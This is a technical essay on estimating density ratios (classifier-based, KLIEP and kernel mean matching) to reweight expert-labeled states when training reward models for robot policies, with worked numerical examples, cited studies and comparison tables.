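Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) point out in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* that the minimizer of the classification loss is the ratio itself, even without constraining the weights to average one. Some other classification losses recover the ratio only up to an unknown constant.

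In practice, a classifier gets close to the minimum expected loss but doesn't reach it. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) shows that if the loss is close enough to the minimum, the estimated ratio is the exact ratio of two other distributions, one near p and one near q in KL divergence. This guarantee still allows large errors at a few rare states, because two distributions can be close to p and q overall and have a very different ratio there. The paper truncates the weights before using them.

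### A slope error in the running example

With labeled states from N(0,1) and visited states from N(1,1), the log of the visited-to-labeled density ratio is x − 1/2. Logistic regression models the log odds as a straight line, so with balanced samples the true slope is 1 and the true intercept is −1/2. With 50 visited states for every labeled one, the intercept rises to 3.4 and the slope stays at 1.

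Logistic regression can represent the log ratio whenever p and q belong to the same exponential family (a class of distributions that includes the normal and the gamma) and its inputs include the functions of the state that appear in the log ratio. If the visited states had variance 4 instead of 1, the log ratio would contain the term 3x²/8, which a regression on x alone could not represent.

If the estimated slope is 1.2 and the intercept is correct, the weight at x = 3 is exp(3.6 − 0.5), or 22, instead of 12. A slope of 0.8 gives 6.7. Slope errors of this size are common in small samples. With 75 independent states in each class, the standard error of the slope is about 0.2.

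The damage to the reward model is smaller than one might expect from these numbers. Up to a constant, weights with a slope of 1.2 are correct for a policy that visits N(1.2,1), so they fit the reward model to a slightly wrong distribution of states. When a straight line is fitted to the reward −x² with these weights, its mean squared error on the true visited states is 2.16 in large samples, compared with 2 for perfect weights and 7 for no weights. The error in the slope matters more for evaluation. With the intercept unchanged, the weights average 1.25 over labeled states, so even a reward model with the same loss everywhere would appear 25% worse than it is.

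### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy on held-out states, the obvious measure of a classifier, is almost unrelated to the quality of the weights. It depends only on which side of the threshold each state falls, while the weight also depends on how far the state is from the threshold. In the running example, the best possible classifier assigns 69% of balanced samples correctly. A slope of 1.2 lowers this by 0.06 percentage points. A slope of 3 with an intercept of −1.5 leaves accuracy unchanged because the threshold stays at x = 0.5, but the weight at x = 3 becomes 1,808.

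High accuracy is not desirable in itself. If the states the policy visited had the same distribution as the expert-labeled states, the correct classifier would do no better than chance. Rhodes and colleagues find that when p and q are far apart, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still give a poor estimate of the ratio.

The classifier needs to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the held-out states it gives a probability of 0.8 should be visited ones. *KMM-CP* (2026) lists sensitivity to calibration among the weaknesses of classifier-based weights. The weights are most sensitive when the probability is near 0 or 1. In the drawer example with 50,000 visited frames, a classifier that outputs 0.9990 for wrong-drawer frames instead of 0.9983 gives them a weight of 20 instead of 12. A standard calibration plot, which divides the probabilities into ten equal bins, would hide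 this error in the top bin. Grouping held-out states by estimated weight is more informative. The group with weights near 12 should contain a share of all visited states that is about 12 times its share of all labeled states.

A developer can often repair poor calibration without retraining. In *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers*, Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe (2015) prove that if the classifier's score always rises with the true ratio, then w(s) equals the density of the score among visited states divided by its density among labeled states. These two densities are easy to estimate because the score is a single number. The paper applies this result to particle physics, where simulators produce samples but no densities. Isotonic regression, which fits a nondecreasing function from scores to probabilities, is an alternative. Either method would correct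 the slope of 3 in the running example, because that classifier still ranks the states correctly. Cranmer and colleagues expect tree-based classifiers to do worse with little data, since their scores change in steps and may not always rise with the ratio.

A calibrated classifier can still give inaccurate weights. For example, a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every state in a balanced sample is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every state a weight of one. In general, the weight from a calibrated classifier is the average of the true ratio over all labeled states with the same score, so states with different true ratios get the same weight if their scores are equal.

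The held-out logistic loss can detect this failure, because only the true ratio minimizes it. But errors in the tails barely change the loss. In the running example, the slope error of 0.2 raises the expected loss by only about 0.004 nats. It also helps to check the average weight over held-out labeled states, which should be close to one. With 1,000 such states, it should lie between about 0.92 and 1.08. The average rises to 1.25 with a slope of 1.2 and falls to 0.84 with a slope of 0.8.

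### Weighting states that the classifier did not train on

The labeled states that need weights also form class 0 in the classifier's training set. Training lowers D at these states, so their weights come out too small.

Suppose the classifier estimates D at each state from the 13 nearest states in the pool, with balanced samples. Near x = 3, about 12 of every 13 states are visited, which gives the correct weight of 12. But a labeled state at x = 3 is one of its own 13 nearest states, and of the other 12, about 11 are visited and one is labeled. Its weight is therefore 11/2, less than half the correct value. At x = 0, where labeled neighbors are common, the same effect lowers the weight by only about 12%, so the bias is worst where the weights are largest. In the extreme case, a neural network memorizes its training set, D is close to zero for every labeled state, and the remaining differences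 between the weights mean very little.

The solution is cross-fitting, in which the developer divides both samples into, say, five parts, trains five classifiers that each leave out one part, and weights each labeled state with the classifier that did not train on it. With robot data, each episode should stay within one part, because a classifier trained on one frame has in effect trained on the neighboring frames.

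*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift* (Uehara, Kato and Yasui, 2020) uses cross-fitting to estimate how well a new decision rule, for example in medicine, would do on a new population. Standard theory for such estimates limits how complex the fitted functions can be. Flexible models often violate this limit, called the Donsker condition, but cross-fitting makes it unnecessary. The paper's guarantee applies to an estimator that combines the weights with a separate prediction of the outcome, so it doesn't extend directly to training a reward model on weighted labels.

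Cross-fitting removes the bias from reusing the same states, but it cannot correct a classifier that is overconfident on new states as well.

### Regularization and early stopping

A penalty on the classifier's parameters pulls the weights toward one. In the running example with balanced samples, an L2 penalty on the slope reduces it from 1 to some smaller value b and leaves the threshold at x = 0.5. The estimated weight is then

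exp(b · (x − 1/2)) = w(x)^b,

the true weight raised to the power b. With b = 0.5, the weight at x = 3 is 3.5 instead of 12.

This partial correction can be a good compromise. At b = 0.5, the straight-line reward model has a mean squared error of 3.06 on visited states in large samples, so half the slope gives almost 80% of the improvement. The effective sample size rises from 37% to 78% of the number of labels. However, the classifier's penalty determines the strength of the correction, and a developer who sets the penalty by habit may not realize this.

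Early stopping has a similar effect. If training starts from a slope of zero, the slope climbs toward 1, and stopping partway leaves it between the two. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats early stopping and the penalty together for kernel methods with squared loss, where the stopping time acts like the inverse of the penalty strength. With many features, both methods preserve the patterns along which the states vary most and suppress the weaker ones, so a failure visible in only a small part of the image may have little influence on the weights.

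Bickel and colleagues recommend choosing the classifier penalty that maximizes the likelihood of held-out states, which is equivalent to minimizing the held-out logistic loss. Cross-validation on the weighted labels can then set the final model's penalty. Kernel mean matching can't be tuned on held-out states in this way, because it assigns weights only to the states it was fitted on.

Their experiments show that the method can work on high-dimensional data when the models are simple. They trained linear spam filters on 1,000 emails from mixed sources and applied them to nine personal inboxes, using up to 2,048 unlabeled emails from each inbox to estimate the ratio. They measured the AUC, the probability that a filter scores a random spam email above a random legitimate one. Without weights, the AUC averaged 0.994. With about 1,000 unlabeled emails, the best method, which fitted the ratio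 and the filter jointly, reduced the gap to a perfect score by 30%. Training a classifier first and then a weighted filter is simpler and performed similarly well. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing them did no better than using no weights.

On a second task, sorting computer science papers by field after a shift in publication date, the joint method closed 15% of the gap. On landmine detection, where the unweighted AUC was only 0.64, it added less than 0.01. In all three tasks the differences between training and test data were real, but the emails and papers were word counts, which suit linear classifiers better than camera frames do.

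### The logistic loss among other losses

The logistic loss belongs to a family of losses that recover the ratio. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, describe the family through the Bregman divergence. For a strictly convex function φ, the divergence between the true weight w and an estimate v is

φ(w) − φ(v) − φ′(v) · (w − v),

the gap at w between φ and its tangent line at v. It is zero only when v = w. Averaging it over labeled states seems to require knowing w, but w appears in only two places. The average of φ(w) does not depend on the estimate, so we can drop it. And the average of w · φ′(v) over labeled states equals the average of φ′(v) over visited states, by the same identity that justifies the weighted loss. What remains is

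E_q[v · φ′(v) − φ(v)] − E_p[φ′(v)],

which we can estimate from the two samples.

Choosing φ(v) = v · log v − (v + 1) · log(v + 1) gives the logistic loss for balanced samples, where v is the odds. Choosing φ(v) = (v − 1)² gives least-squares fitting, which minimizes E_q[v²] − 2 · E_p[v], up to a constant. Choosing φ(v) = v · log v gives KLIEP.

All these losses lead to the same ratio with unlimited data and a flexible model, but with limited data they differ in which errors they penalize most. Suppose an estimate is 82% too high, as at x = 3 with a slope of 1.2. Under least squares, this error adds about 400 times as much to the loss at x = 3, where the weight should be 12, as at x = 0, where it should be 0.61. Under the logistic loss it adds only twice as much, so the logistic loss comes closer to penalizing proportional errors equally. Least squares emphasizes errors in the largest weights,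 which makes it more sensitive to the few labeled states that have them.

### Theory for ratios without an upper bound

Xu and colleagues drop the usual assumption that the ratio w is bounded, for neural networks trained with the least-squares or logistic loss. Their main condition is that the probability of w exceeding t among labeled states falls at least exponentially in t. The ratio must also grow no faster than a power of the state's size. The logistic loss needs a similar condition on 1/w, because that loss changes sharply when w is near zero.

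Under these conditions, the mean squared error of the estimated ratio shrinks like n^(−2β/(d + 2β)), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of states in each sample, d is the number of dimensions, and β measures the smoothness of the ratio. If β = 2, halving this error takes about 2.4 times as much data in one dimension and about 67 million times as much in 100 dimensions.

The running example does not meet the conditions, as Xu and colleagues note for normal distributions with different means. Its ratio grows exponentially in x, so large weights are too common. Liu, Fan and colleagues use a weaker condition, that the average of w^k over labeled states is finite for some power k above 2. The running example meets this condition for every such k. However, they also assume that the states lie in a compact space, which excludes a normal distribution on the whole line.

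Their estimator first fits the relative density ratio, which divides p by a mixture of p and q and so has a fixed upper bound. It then caps the result and converts it to an estimate of w. With an equal mixture, the relative ratio is 2D(s), twice the output of a balanced classifier. The cap is needed because the conversion magnifies small errors near the upper bound, just as computing the odds does near D = 1.

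In simulations, Xu and colleagues drew states from gamma distributions and fitted the ratio by least squares. In one dimension, the mean squared error on labeled states was 0.10 with 200 states from each distribution, compared with 1 when every weight is set to one. In five dimensions, the error was 4.0 with 200 states and 1.4 with 3,000, compared with 5 when every weight is set to one.

They then trained networks for a five-dimensional regression task. With 3,000 labels and little noise, the mean squared error on the target distribution was 0.12 without weights, 0.33 with estimated weights and 0.19 with exact weights. The unweighted network did best at every sample size and noise level they tried. These networks were flexible enough to learn the true function, so the simulations do not test the misspecified case. Replacing the exact ratio with an estimate made the weighted fit considerably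 worse in every setting, but the ratio classifier had only 500 target states, far fewer than a robot policy can supply.

### The discriminator in adversarial imitation

Adversarial imitation learning trains a very similar classifier but uses its output as a reward. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, a discriminator learns to separate an expert's demonstrations from the current policy's behavior. The discriminator's output provides the reward, so no expert has to score anything. If D is the probability that a state came from the policy, a common reward is −log D, which is higher for behavior that resembles the demonstrations.

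In the drawer example with balanced samples, D is 0.92 for wrong-drawer frames and 0.14 for frames with the requested drawer open. Converted to imitation rewards, these values are 0.08 and 1.95, so the policy learns to avoid the wrong drawer because it is rare in the demonstrations. Converted to density ratios, they are 12 and 0.17, so the wrong-drawer frames get the most weight in training the reward model, and only the expert's labels determine whether those frames are good or bad. If the policy found a better way to open the drawer that was absent from the demonstrations, the imitation reward would penalize it, while the density ratio would give those frames more weight in training, provided the expert had labeled some of them.

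Classifier errors also affect the two uses differently. An imitation policy trains directly against the discriminator's output and can exploit its errors, so the discriminator has to keep training as the policy changes. In density-ratio weighting, a classifier error changes how much each label counts in training the reward model, and it reaches the policy only through that model.

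## Estimating the ratio by matching samples: KLIEP and kernel mean matching

A classifier estimates the density ratio indirectly, by predicting which sample a state came from. KLIEP and kernel mean matching (KMM) instead compute weights that make the labeled sample resemble the visited one. Jiayuan Huang, Arthur Gretton and co-authors introduced KMM in 2006, and Masashi Sugiyama and co-authors introduced KLIEP in 2007. KLIEP measures the resemblance by KL divergence and fits a weight function that applies to any state. KMM compares average features and calculates one weight for each labeled state.

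Both methods need a kernel, a function K(s, z) that measures how similar two states are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

K(s, z) = exp(−‖s − z‖² / (2h²)),

which is 1 for identical states and falls to almost zero once the distance between them is several times the width h.

### What KLIEP maximizes

Let v be an estimate of the true ratio w. Multiplying the labeled distribution q by v gives a new distribution v·q, which equals p if v is exactly right. KLIEP looks for the v that minimizes the KL divergence between p and v·q:

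KL(p ‖ v·q) = E_p[log(p(s) / (v(s) · q(s)))] = KL(p ‖ q) − E_p[log v(s)].

The first term on the right doesn't depend on v, so KLIEP only has to make the average of log v over visited states as large as possible. Without a constraint this has no solution, because doubling every weight always raises the average. But v·q must be a probability distribution, so the weights have to average one over labeled states. For labeled states s_1, …, s_n and visited states z_1, …, z_m, the problem is to

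maximize (1/m) · Σ_j log v(z_j)

subject to (1/n) · Σ_i v(s_i) = 1 and v ≥ 0.

In the drawer example, with one weight for each kind of frame, KLIEP maximizes 0.10 log v₁ + 0.30 log v₂ + 0.60 log v₃ subject to 0.60 v₁ + 0.35 v₂ + 0.05 v₃ = 1. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier gives v₁ = 0.10/0.60, v₂ = 0.30/0.35 and v₃ = 0.60/0.05, which are the correct weights of 0.17, 0.86 and 12.

Camera frames never repeat exactly, so similar frames have to share information. KLIEP models the weight function as a sum of kernels centered on visited states,

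v(s) = Σ_l α_l · K(s, z_l), with every α_l ≥ 0.

The centers are visited states because the weight may need to be large there. The estimate falls to zero far from every center, which is usually right because states the policy rarely visits should have small weights. In the running example, with labeled states from N(0,1) and visited states from N(1,1), this fails on the right, where the true weight keeps rising with x but the estimate falls to zero beyond the largest visited state. With 100 visited states, the largest is typically near x = 3.5, and only about 1 in 4,000 labeled states lies beyond it.

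### The KLIEP algorithm

Let b_l be the average similarity between center z_l and the labeled states, (1/n) · Σ_i K(s_i, z_l). The constraint then becomes Σ_l α_l · b_l = 1, and gradient ascent can solve the problem:

1. Choose the centers, either all the visited states or a random subset of them. Compute the similarity between each center and every state in both samples.
2. Start with equal values of α_l, scaled so that Σ_l α_l · b_l = 1.
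3. Increase each α_l by a small step size times (1/m) · Σ_j K(z_j, z_l) / v(z_j), which is the slope of the objective.
4. Restore the constraints. Add (1 − Σ_k α_k · b_k) · b_l / Σ_k b_k² to each α_l, replace negative values with zero, and divide all the values by the new Σ_l α_l · b_l.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the average log weight of the visited states stops rising.

Step 3 divides by v(z_j), so visited states whose current weight is too low influence the next step most. The objective is concave in the α_l and the constraints are linear, so the algorithm can't get stuck at an inferior local maximum. However, Loog warns in *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (2021, first presented in 2012) that the optimization can be slow.

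The developer still has to choose the kernel width h. A very narrow kernel puts a separate spike on each visited state, while a very wide one makes all the weights nearly equal. Portier, Truquet and Yamane (2024) note in *Nearest Neighbor Sampling for Covariate Shift Adaptation* that KLIEP can predict weights for states outside the sample, which makes cross-validation possible. The developer divides the visited states into, say, five parts. For each candidate width, they fit v to four parts and all the labeled states, then average log v over the fifth part, repeating this until each part has been left out once. They then choose the width with the highest average score and fit v again using all the data.

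If the weights average one under q, the held-out score also estimates KL(p ‖ q) − KL(p ‖ v·q), which can't exceed KL(p ‖ q). In the running example, the exact ratio scores 0.5 nats and equal weights score zero. A score of 5 nats would be a warning, because the effective sample size would then be less than 1% of the number of labels.

Cross-validation can fail when the labeled and visited states are far apart, because it holds out visited states but not labeled ones. Suppose the nearest center to a held-out visited state is at distance D, and the nearest labeled state to that center is at a larger distance d. If that center and that labeled state dominate the sums, the held-out state's estimated log weight is roughly (d² − D²)/(2h²), where h is the kernel width, plus terms that barely depend on h. The log weight therefore grows without limit as h shrinks. With d = 3 and D = 1, reducing h from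 1 to 0.5 adds 12 nats, so cross-validation favors the narrowest width available.

A narrow kernel then concentrates the weight on very few labeled states. Each center accounts for a share α_l · b_l of the total weight, and the labeled states divide this share in proportion to their similarity to the center. If the labeled frame nearest a center is 5 kernel widths away and the next is 5.5, the nearest gets about 14 times as much of that center's share. A developer can detect this problem by checking the average weight of held-out labeled frames, as with a classifier.

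### Matching average features

KMM starts from a list of features of each state, φ(s). Suppose a state is a single number x and the features are x and x². If the weighted labeled sample has the same average features as the visited sample, it also has the same mean and variance. Two distributions with the same mean and variance can still differ in other ways, so a short list of features isn't enough. The Gaussian kernel corresponds to an infinite list of features, and two distributions whose averages agree on all of them are identical. The vector of average features, E_p[φ(s)], is the kernel mean embedding of p.

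The true ratio matches the embeddings exactly, because E_q[w(s) · φ(s)] = E_p[φ(s)] by the same identity that justifies the weighted loss. KMM therefore chooses weights v_1, …, v_n for the labeled states that minimize the squared distance between the two sample averages,

‖(1/n) · Σ_i v_i · φ(s_i) − (1/m) · Σ_j φ(z_j)‖².

There is no need to compute the infinite list of features. Expanding the square leaves only products of the form φ(s) · φ(z), and each of these equals K(s, z). One term doesn't involve the weights and drops out. Multiplying the rest by n²/2 gives a quadratic program, a standard optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

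minimize ½ · Σ_i Σ_k v_i · v_k · K(s_i, s_k) − Σ_i κ_i · v_i, where κ_i = (n/m) · Σ_j K(s_i, z_j),

subject to 0 ≤ v_i ≤ B and |(1/n) · Σ_i v_i − 1| ≤ ε.

The κ_i term increases the weight of labeled states that resemble many visited states. The double sum reduces the weight of labeled states that resemble each other, because together they already represent the same region.

The ceiling B stops any single label from dominating the weighted loss. The true weights average exactly one over the whole distribution q, but their average over n labeled states will be slightly off, so the constraint on the average needs a tolerance ε. *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Kouw and Loog, 2016) reports that KMM's inventors recommend ε = B/√n. With B = 12 and 1,000 labels, the average can be anywhere between 0.62 and 1.38. That is generous, since the average of the true weights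 in the drawer example has a standard deviation of only 0.08. With B = 1,000, the tolerance is about 32, so the constraint has practically no effect.

### Two labeled states

Suppose there are two labeled states, at x = 0 and x = 1, and the kernel width is 1. The similarity between them is exp(−1/2), or 0.607. The policy has visited four states, one at x = 0 and three at x = 1, so the correct weights are 0.5 and 1.5. The coefficients are

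κ₁ = (2/4) · (1 + 3 · 0.607) = 1.410 and κ₂ = (2/4) · (0.607 + 3) = 1.803.

Setting the derivatives of the objective to zero gives two equations:

v₁ + 0.607 · v₂ = 1.410

0.607 · v₁ + v₂ = 1.803.

The solution is v₁ = 0.5 and v₂ = 1.5, as it should be. With a ceiling of B = 1.2, the second weight stops at 1.2, and the first rises to 0.68 to partly make up for the missing similarity. The average weight is then 0.94. If the tolerance is zero, the average must be 1, so the first weight rises further, to 0.8.

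The result is less reassuring when the labels don't cover the states the policy visits. Suppose all four visited states are at x = 2. No weighting of the labeled states can reproduce this distribution, and the weights depend on the method, the kernel width and the constraints. The table shows the weights of the labeled states at x = 0 and x = 1, with no effective ceiling on the weights.

| Kernel width | KLIEP | KMM, average fixed at one | KMM, average unconstrained |
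|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 and 1.64 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 and 1.995 | 0.84 and 1.16 | 0 and 0.27 |

Narrowing the kernel has opposite effects on the two methods. KLIEP puts almost all the weight on the nearest label, however far away it is. KMM with a fixed average makes the weights nearly equal, because neither label now resembles the visited states and unequal weights only increase the double sum. The lack of overlap is visible only in the last column, where the average weight falls to 0.61 with the wider kernel and 0.14 with the narrower one. A tight tolerance can therefore hide a lack of overlap that a loose one would reveal.

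### Settings that are hard to validate

Cross-validation can't select the kernel width for KMM, because KMM gives no weights to held-out states. Comparing the minimized distance across widths doesn't work either, because changing the kernel changes the distance measure itself. A very wide kernel compares little more than the means of the two samples, and many sets of weights make that distance almost zero. With a very narrow kernel, no two states count as similar, so equal weights are the best solution.

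Researchers often choose the width by convention. Portier and colleagues set it to 1 for KMM in all their experiments, although they chose KLIEP's width by cross-validation. Kouw and Loog used Silverman's rule of thumb, which sets the width from the sample's size and spread. A developer could also compare settings by the reward model's weighted error on held-out labels. But Portier and colleagues point out that this requires weights for the held-out labels, and it isn't clear which weights to use while the developer is still choosing them.

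A better check compares the weighted labels with the visited states on quantities that a developer can measure. *Stratified Learning* (Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues, 2021) borrows such balance checks from research on the effects of medical treatments. It compares labeled and unlabeled data on the average of each input variable and on the trained model's predictions. Its method divides the data into groups instead of weighting them, but the same checks work for weights. For a reward model, the weighted average of its scores on labeled frames should be close to its plain average on visited frames. A large difference means the weights are wrong in a way that matters for the reward. A small difference is weaker evidence that the weights are right, because the averages can match even when the weights are wrong for a rare failure.

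Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, require this kind of agreement when fitting the ratio. They train a neural network to output the ratio as an importance weight, and constrain the weights to average one and the weighted averages of selected features to match those of the target sample. A penalty on the average squared weight keeps the effective sample size from collapsing. Because the network is a function of the state, it can also give weights to new states, which KMM can't. They report lower classification error on test data than with unweighted training or earlier ratio estimators.

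### From errors in the weights to errors in the reward model

Autenrieth and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Corinna Cortes and co-authors that analyzes how errors in estimated weights affect the predictor trained with them. Enabe and Provasi derive the effect on the weighted loss itself. If a developer uses v instead of the true ratio w, the expected weighted loss differs from the loss on visited states by

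E_p[L(s)] − E_q[v(s) · L(s)] = E_q[(w(s) − v(s)) · L(s)].

More labels don't reduce this bias. If the loss never exceeds C, the bias is at most C · E_q[|w(s) − v(s)|], so it is small when the weights are accurate on average over labeled states.

In the drawer example, suppose the estimated weight of wrong-drawer frames is 20 instead of 12, and the other weights are correct. The bias is then 0.05 × 8 × 0.40 = 0.16, which raises the estimated error rate from 0.257 to 0.417. KLIEP could not produce these weights, because it constrains the weights to average one over the labeled sample. Wrong-drawer frames make up 5% of that sample, so if their weight were 20, all the other weights would have to be zero.

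The same identity limits the damage to the trained model. Let L_v(s) be the loss at s of the reward model that minimizes the v-weighted loss, and L_w(s) the loss of the one that minimizes the true loss on visited states. The first model's v-weighted loss is no higher than the second's, so

E_p[L_v(s)] − E_p[L_w(s)] ≤ E_q[(w(s) − v(s)) · (L_v(s) − L_w(s))] ≤ C · E_q[|w(s) − v(s)|].

The middle expression shows that an error in the weights matters only at states where the two models' losses differ. Moderate errors can therefore distort an evaluation badly while doing little harm to training. The bound leaves out sampling error, which can be the bigger problem when a few labels have most of the weight.

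Weights also affect the model when a developer uses them to choose its settings. Kouw and Loog tested whether weighting the validation data leads to the right L2 penalty for a linear classifier. They drew 100 training points from two classes centered at −1 and 1, each with variance 1, and test data from classes with the same centers but different variances. The table gives the average penalty chosen over 100 repetitions in three of the six cases they tested.

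| Test variance | No weights | KLIEP | KMM | Exact ratio | Best penalty on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 46 | 102 |
| 4 | 4 | 17 | −14 | 77 | 296 |

KLIEP and KMM did hardly better than no weights, given the reported standard errors of around 20. But even the exact ratio led to a penalty far below the best one. One reason is that the average squared weight is infinite at a variance of 4, so a few validation points determine the result. The experiment's design may be another reason, because the labeling rule also changes if the classes keep their centers but spread out. A point at x = 1 belongs to the upper class with probability 0.88 in training and 0.62 at a test variance of 4, and weighting the inputs cannot correct that.

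Kouw and Loog found a similar pattern in heart disease data from four hospitals, training on one hospital and testing on another. In 10 of the 12 pairs, every estimator chose a penalty smaller than the best one, often by hundreds. The penalty KLIEP chose never averaged above 4. They conclude that KLIEP's weights were close to one and made little difference compared with ordinary validation.

### Tests against unweighted training

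In *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift*, Feng, He and colleagues (2023) used KLIEP to test when weighting improves a flexible model. They fitted a sine curve by kernel quantile regression, which predicts a chosen percentile of the labels, with 500 labeled and 1,000 unlabeled points in the main comparison. When the inputs shifted from N(0,0.4) to N(0.5,0.3), which keeps the ratio bounded, the weighted and unweighted models had almost the same error. When the inputs shifted from N(0,0.3) to N(1,0.5), where the ratio is unbounded but the average of its square is finite, the weighted model was more accurate at every penalty strength they tried. Adding unlabeled points made little difference in either setting.

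This qualifies the rule that a correctly specified model needs no weights. Feng and colleagues assume that the model class contains the true function, but a penalty on complexity prevents the model from fitting it everywhere with limited data. Unweighted training uses the model's limited flexibility where labels are common, and a bounded ratio limits how much this can hurt elsewhere. When the ratio is unbounded, as in the running example, they prove a much better error bound for weighted training, with the weights capped at a level that rises with the number of labels. However, their proofs assume that the exact ratio is known, and they describe extending the proofs to estimated ratios as difficult.

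They also trained support vector machines, a type of kernel classifier, to distinguish two varieties of raisin from seven measurements. They created the shift by making one measurement affect which of the 900 raisins entered the training set. Weighted training was clearly more accurate than unweighted training, and limiting the largest weights improved accuracy slightly.

KLIEP did much worse in a test with more inputs and a more realistic selection of labels. Autenrieth and colleagues used a random forest with 102 input variables to classify 21,318 simulated supernovae. Of these, 1,102 had labels, and most of those were bright, as in real surveys. The table gives the AUC, the same measure as in the spam-filter tests.

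| Training method | AUC on unlabeled supernovae |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.902 |
| Weights from a classifier | 0.921 |
| Weights from nearest neighbors | 0.923 |
| StratLearn | 0.958 |
| 1,102 representative labels | 0.972 |

KLIEP is missing from the table because it failed to produce weights. The paper doesn't explain why, but Gaussian similarities can become so small in 102 dimensions that a computer rounds them to zero, which would make KLIEP's constraint impossible to satisfy.

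The best weights closed 30% of the gap between no correction and representative labels, while Autenrieth and colleagues' own method, StratLearn, closed 80%. StratLearn uses a classifier to estimate the probability that each object belongs to the labeled sample, sorts the objects into five groups by this probability, and trains a separate model in each group. A large error in an extreme probability does no harm unless it moves the object to a different group. The method still needs some labels in each group. Three of the five groups together contained 63% of the unlabeled supernovae but only 24 labeled ones, so the team added labels from a group that had more.

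A second test was to estimate the distances of galaxies from five measurements of brightness and color. StratLearn had the lowest error, and its advantage over weighting grew with the addition of 10 or 50 columns of pure noise. Training separate reward models has a disadvantage that these tests don't measure. The scores may jump at the boundary between two groups, and a policy can learn to cross it for the extra reward.

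### Comparisons between the estimators

Unconstrained least-squares importance fitting (uLSIF), a variant of KLIEP, computes the α_l in closed form, without iterating. Some of these weights can be negative, and uLSIF sets those to zero.

Loog compared KLIEP and uLSIF with nearest-neighbor weighting, a much simpler method. It assigns each visited state to the closest labeled state, then weights each labeled state by the number of visited states assigned to it. A smoothed version adds one to every count so that no labeled state gets zero weight. Loog tested these methods on 14 public classification datasets, after removing about 80% of the training data from two regions of each. KLIEP returned no usable weights on four of the datasets. On satellite images with a linear classifier and the larger training set, the error rate was 21.3% with KLIEP, 20.1% with uLSIF and 16.9% with smoothed nearest-neighbor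 weights. The smoothed version was best in 16 of the 28 tests with a quadratic classifier.

Portier and colleagues avoid calculating weights by giving each visited state the label of its nearest labeled state, then training on the visited states. In their simplest experiment, labeled points filled a cube evenly and visited points filled half of it evenly, so the true ratio was 2 in one half and zero in the other. Their method and KMM estimated the average label on visited points most accurately in 5 and 10 dimensions. In a linear regression on artificial data, KMM was the most accurate in those dimensions with 50 to 500 samples. But in a third experiment, which estimated the loss of a fixed model, KMM sometimes did worse than using no weights.

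On standard datasets, no method was consistently best. Portier and colleagues created the shift by selecting test data unevenly, and repeated each test 50 times.

| Dataset and measure | KMM | KLIEP | Nearest-neighbor labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, squared error | 3,831 | 3,221 | 3,470 |
| California housing, squared error | 3.70 | 2.90 | 0.146 |
| Breast cancer, accuracy | 95.9% | 96.5% | 96.3% |
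| Twonorm (artificial data), accuracy | 95.8% | 94.8% | 93.3% |

The large errors on California housing varied widely between repetitions, which suggests the weights were badly wrong in some of them. Neither this comparison nor Loog's includes an unweighted model, so they show which estimator did better but not whether weighting helped.

On California housing, the nearest-neighbor method took 0.008 seconds, KMM 0.4 seconds and KLIEP 30 seconds. Most of KLIEP's time went into cross-validation, which is not part of KMM. Using only 100 kernel centers reduced KLIEP's time to 17 seconds and barely changed its accuracy on any of the four datasets.

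With robot data, the number of centers can determine whether KLIEP fits in memory. If all 50,000 visited frames are centers, KLIEP needs 2.5 billion similarities between visited frames alone, which take 20 gigabytes in double precision. With 100 centers it needs 5 million. KMM stores the similarities between all pairs of labeled frames, or a million for 1,000 labels. It compares each visited frame with the labeled frames once and keeps only the totals κ_i. KMM is therefore practical with few labels and many visited frames, but its memory use grows with the square of the number of labels.

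| | Classifier | KLIEP | KMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the method fits | The probability that a state comes from the visited sample | A weight function made of kernels on visited states | One weight for each labeled state |
| Weights for new states | Yes | Yes | No, only by solving the problem again |
| How to choose the settings | Logistic loss on held-out states | Average log weight on held-out visited states | Convention, or balance checks on measured quantities |
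| Cost as the number of frames grows | Proportional to the number of frames for each pass through the data | Number of frames times number of centers at each step, repeated for every candidate width | Square of the number of labeled frames in memory, and up to the cube in time with a general solver |
| Behavior where labeled states are rare | Probabilities near one turn small errors into large errors in the weights | The nearest labeled frames get most of the weight, especially with a narrow kernel | Weights stop at B. With a narrow kernel they become nearly equal, or their average falls below one if the tolerance allows it |

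## Why ratio estimates fail on high-dimensional observations

Density-ratio weighting can fail on camera images for four reasons. The true ratio may be so extreme that even exact weights are useless. The labeled and visited samples may be too far apart to determine the ratio. The ratio may depend mainly on something irrelevant to the reward, such as the lighting. And a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels may give every pair of images about the same similarity, which undermines KLIEP and KMM.

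### Small shifts add up

Suppose a state consists of 100 independent features. Each follows N(0,1) in the labeled data and N(0.5,1) under the policy, a shift of half a standard deviation. From any one feature, the best classifier can tell labeled from visited states only 60% of the time. But the log weight adds up a small term for every feature:

log w(s) = Σ_i (x_i/2 − 1/8) = ½ · Σ_i x_i − 12.5.

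The log weight averages 12.5 on visited states and −12.5 on labeled states, with a standard deviation of 5 on both, so the KL divergence is 12.5 nats. The best classifier is now 99.4% accurate, and the average squared weight over labeled states is e^25, or 72 billion.

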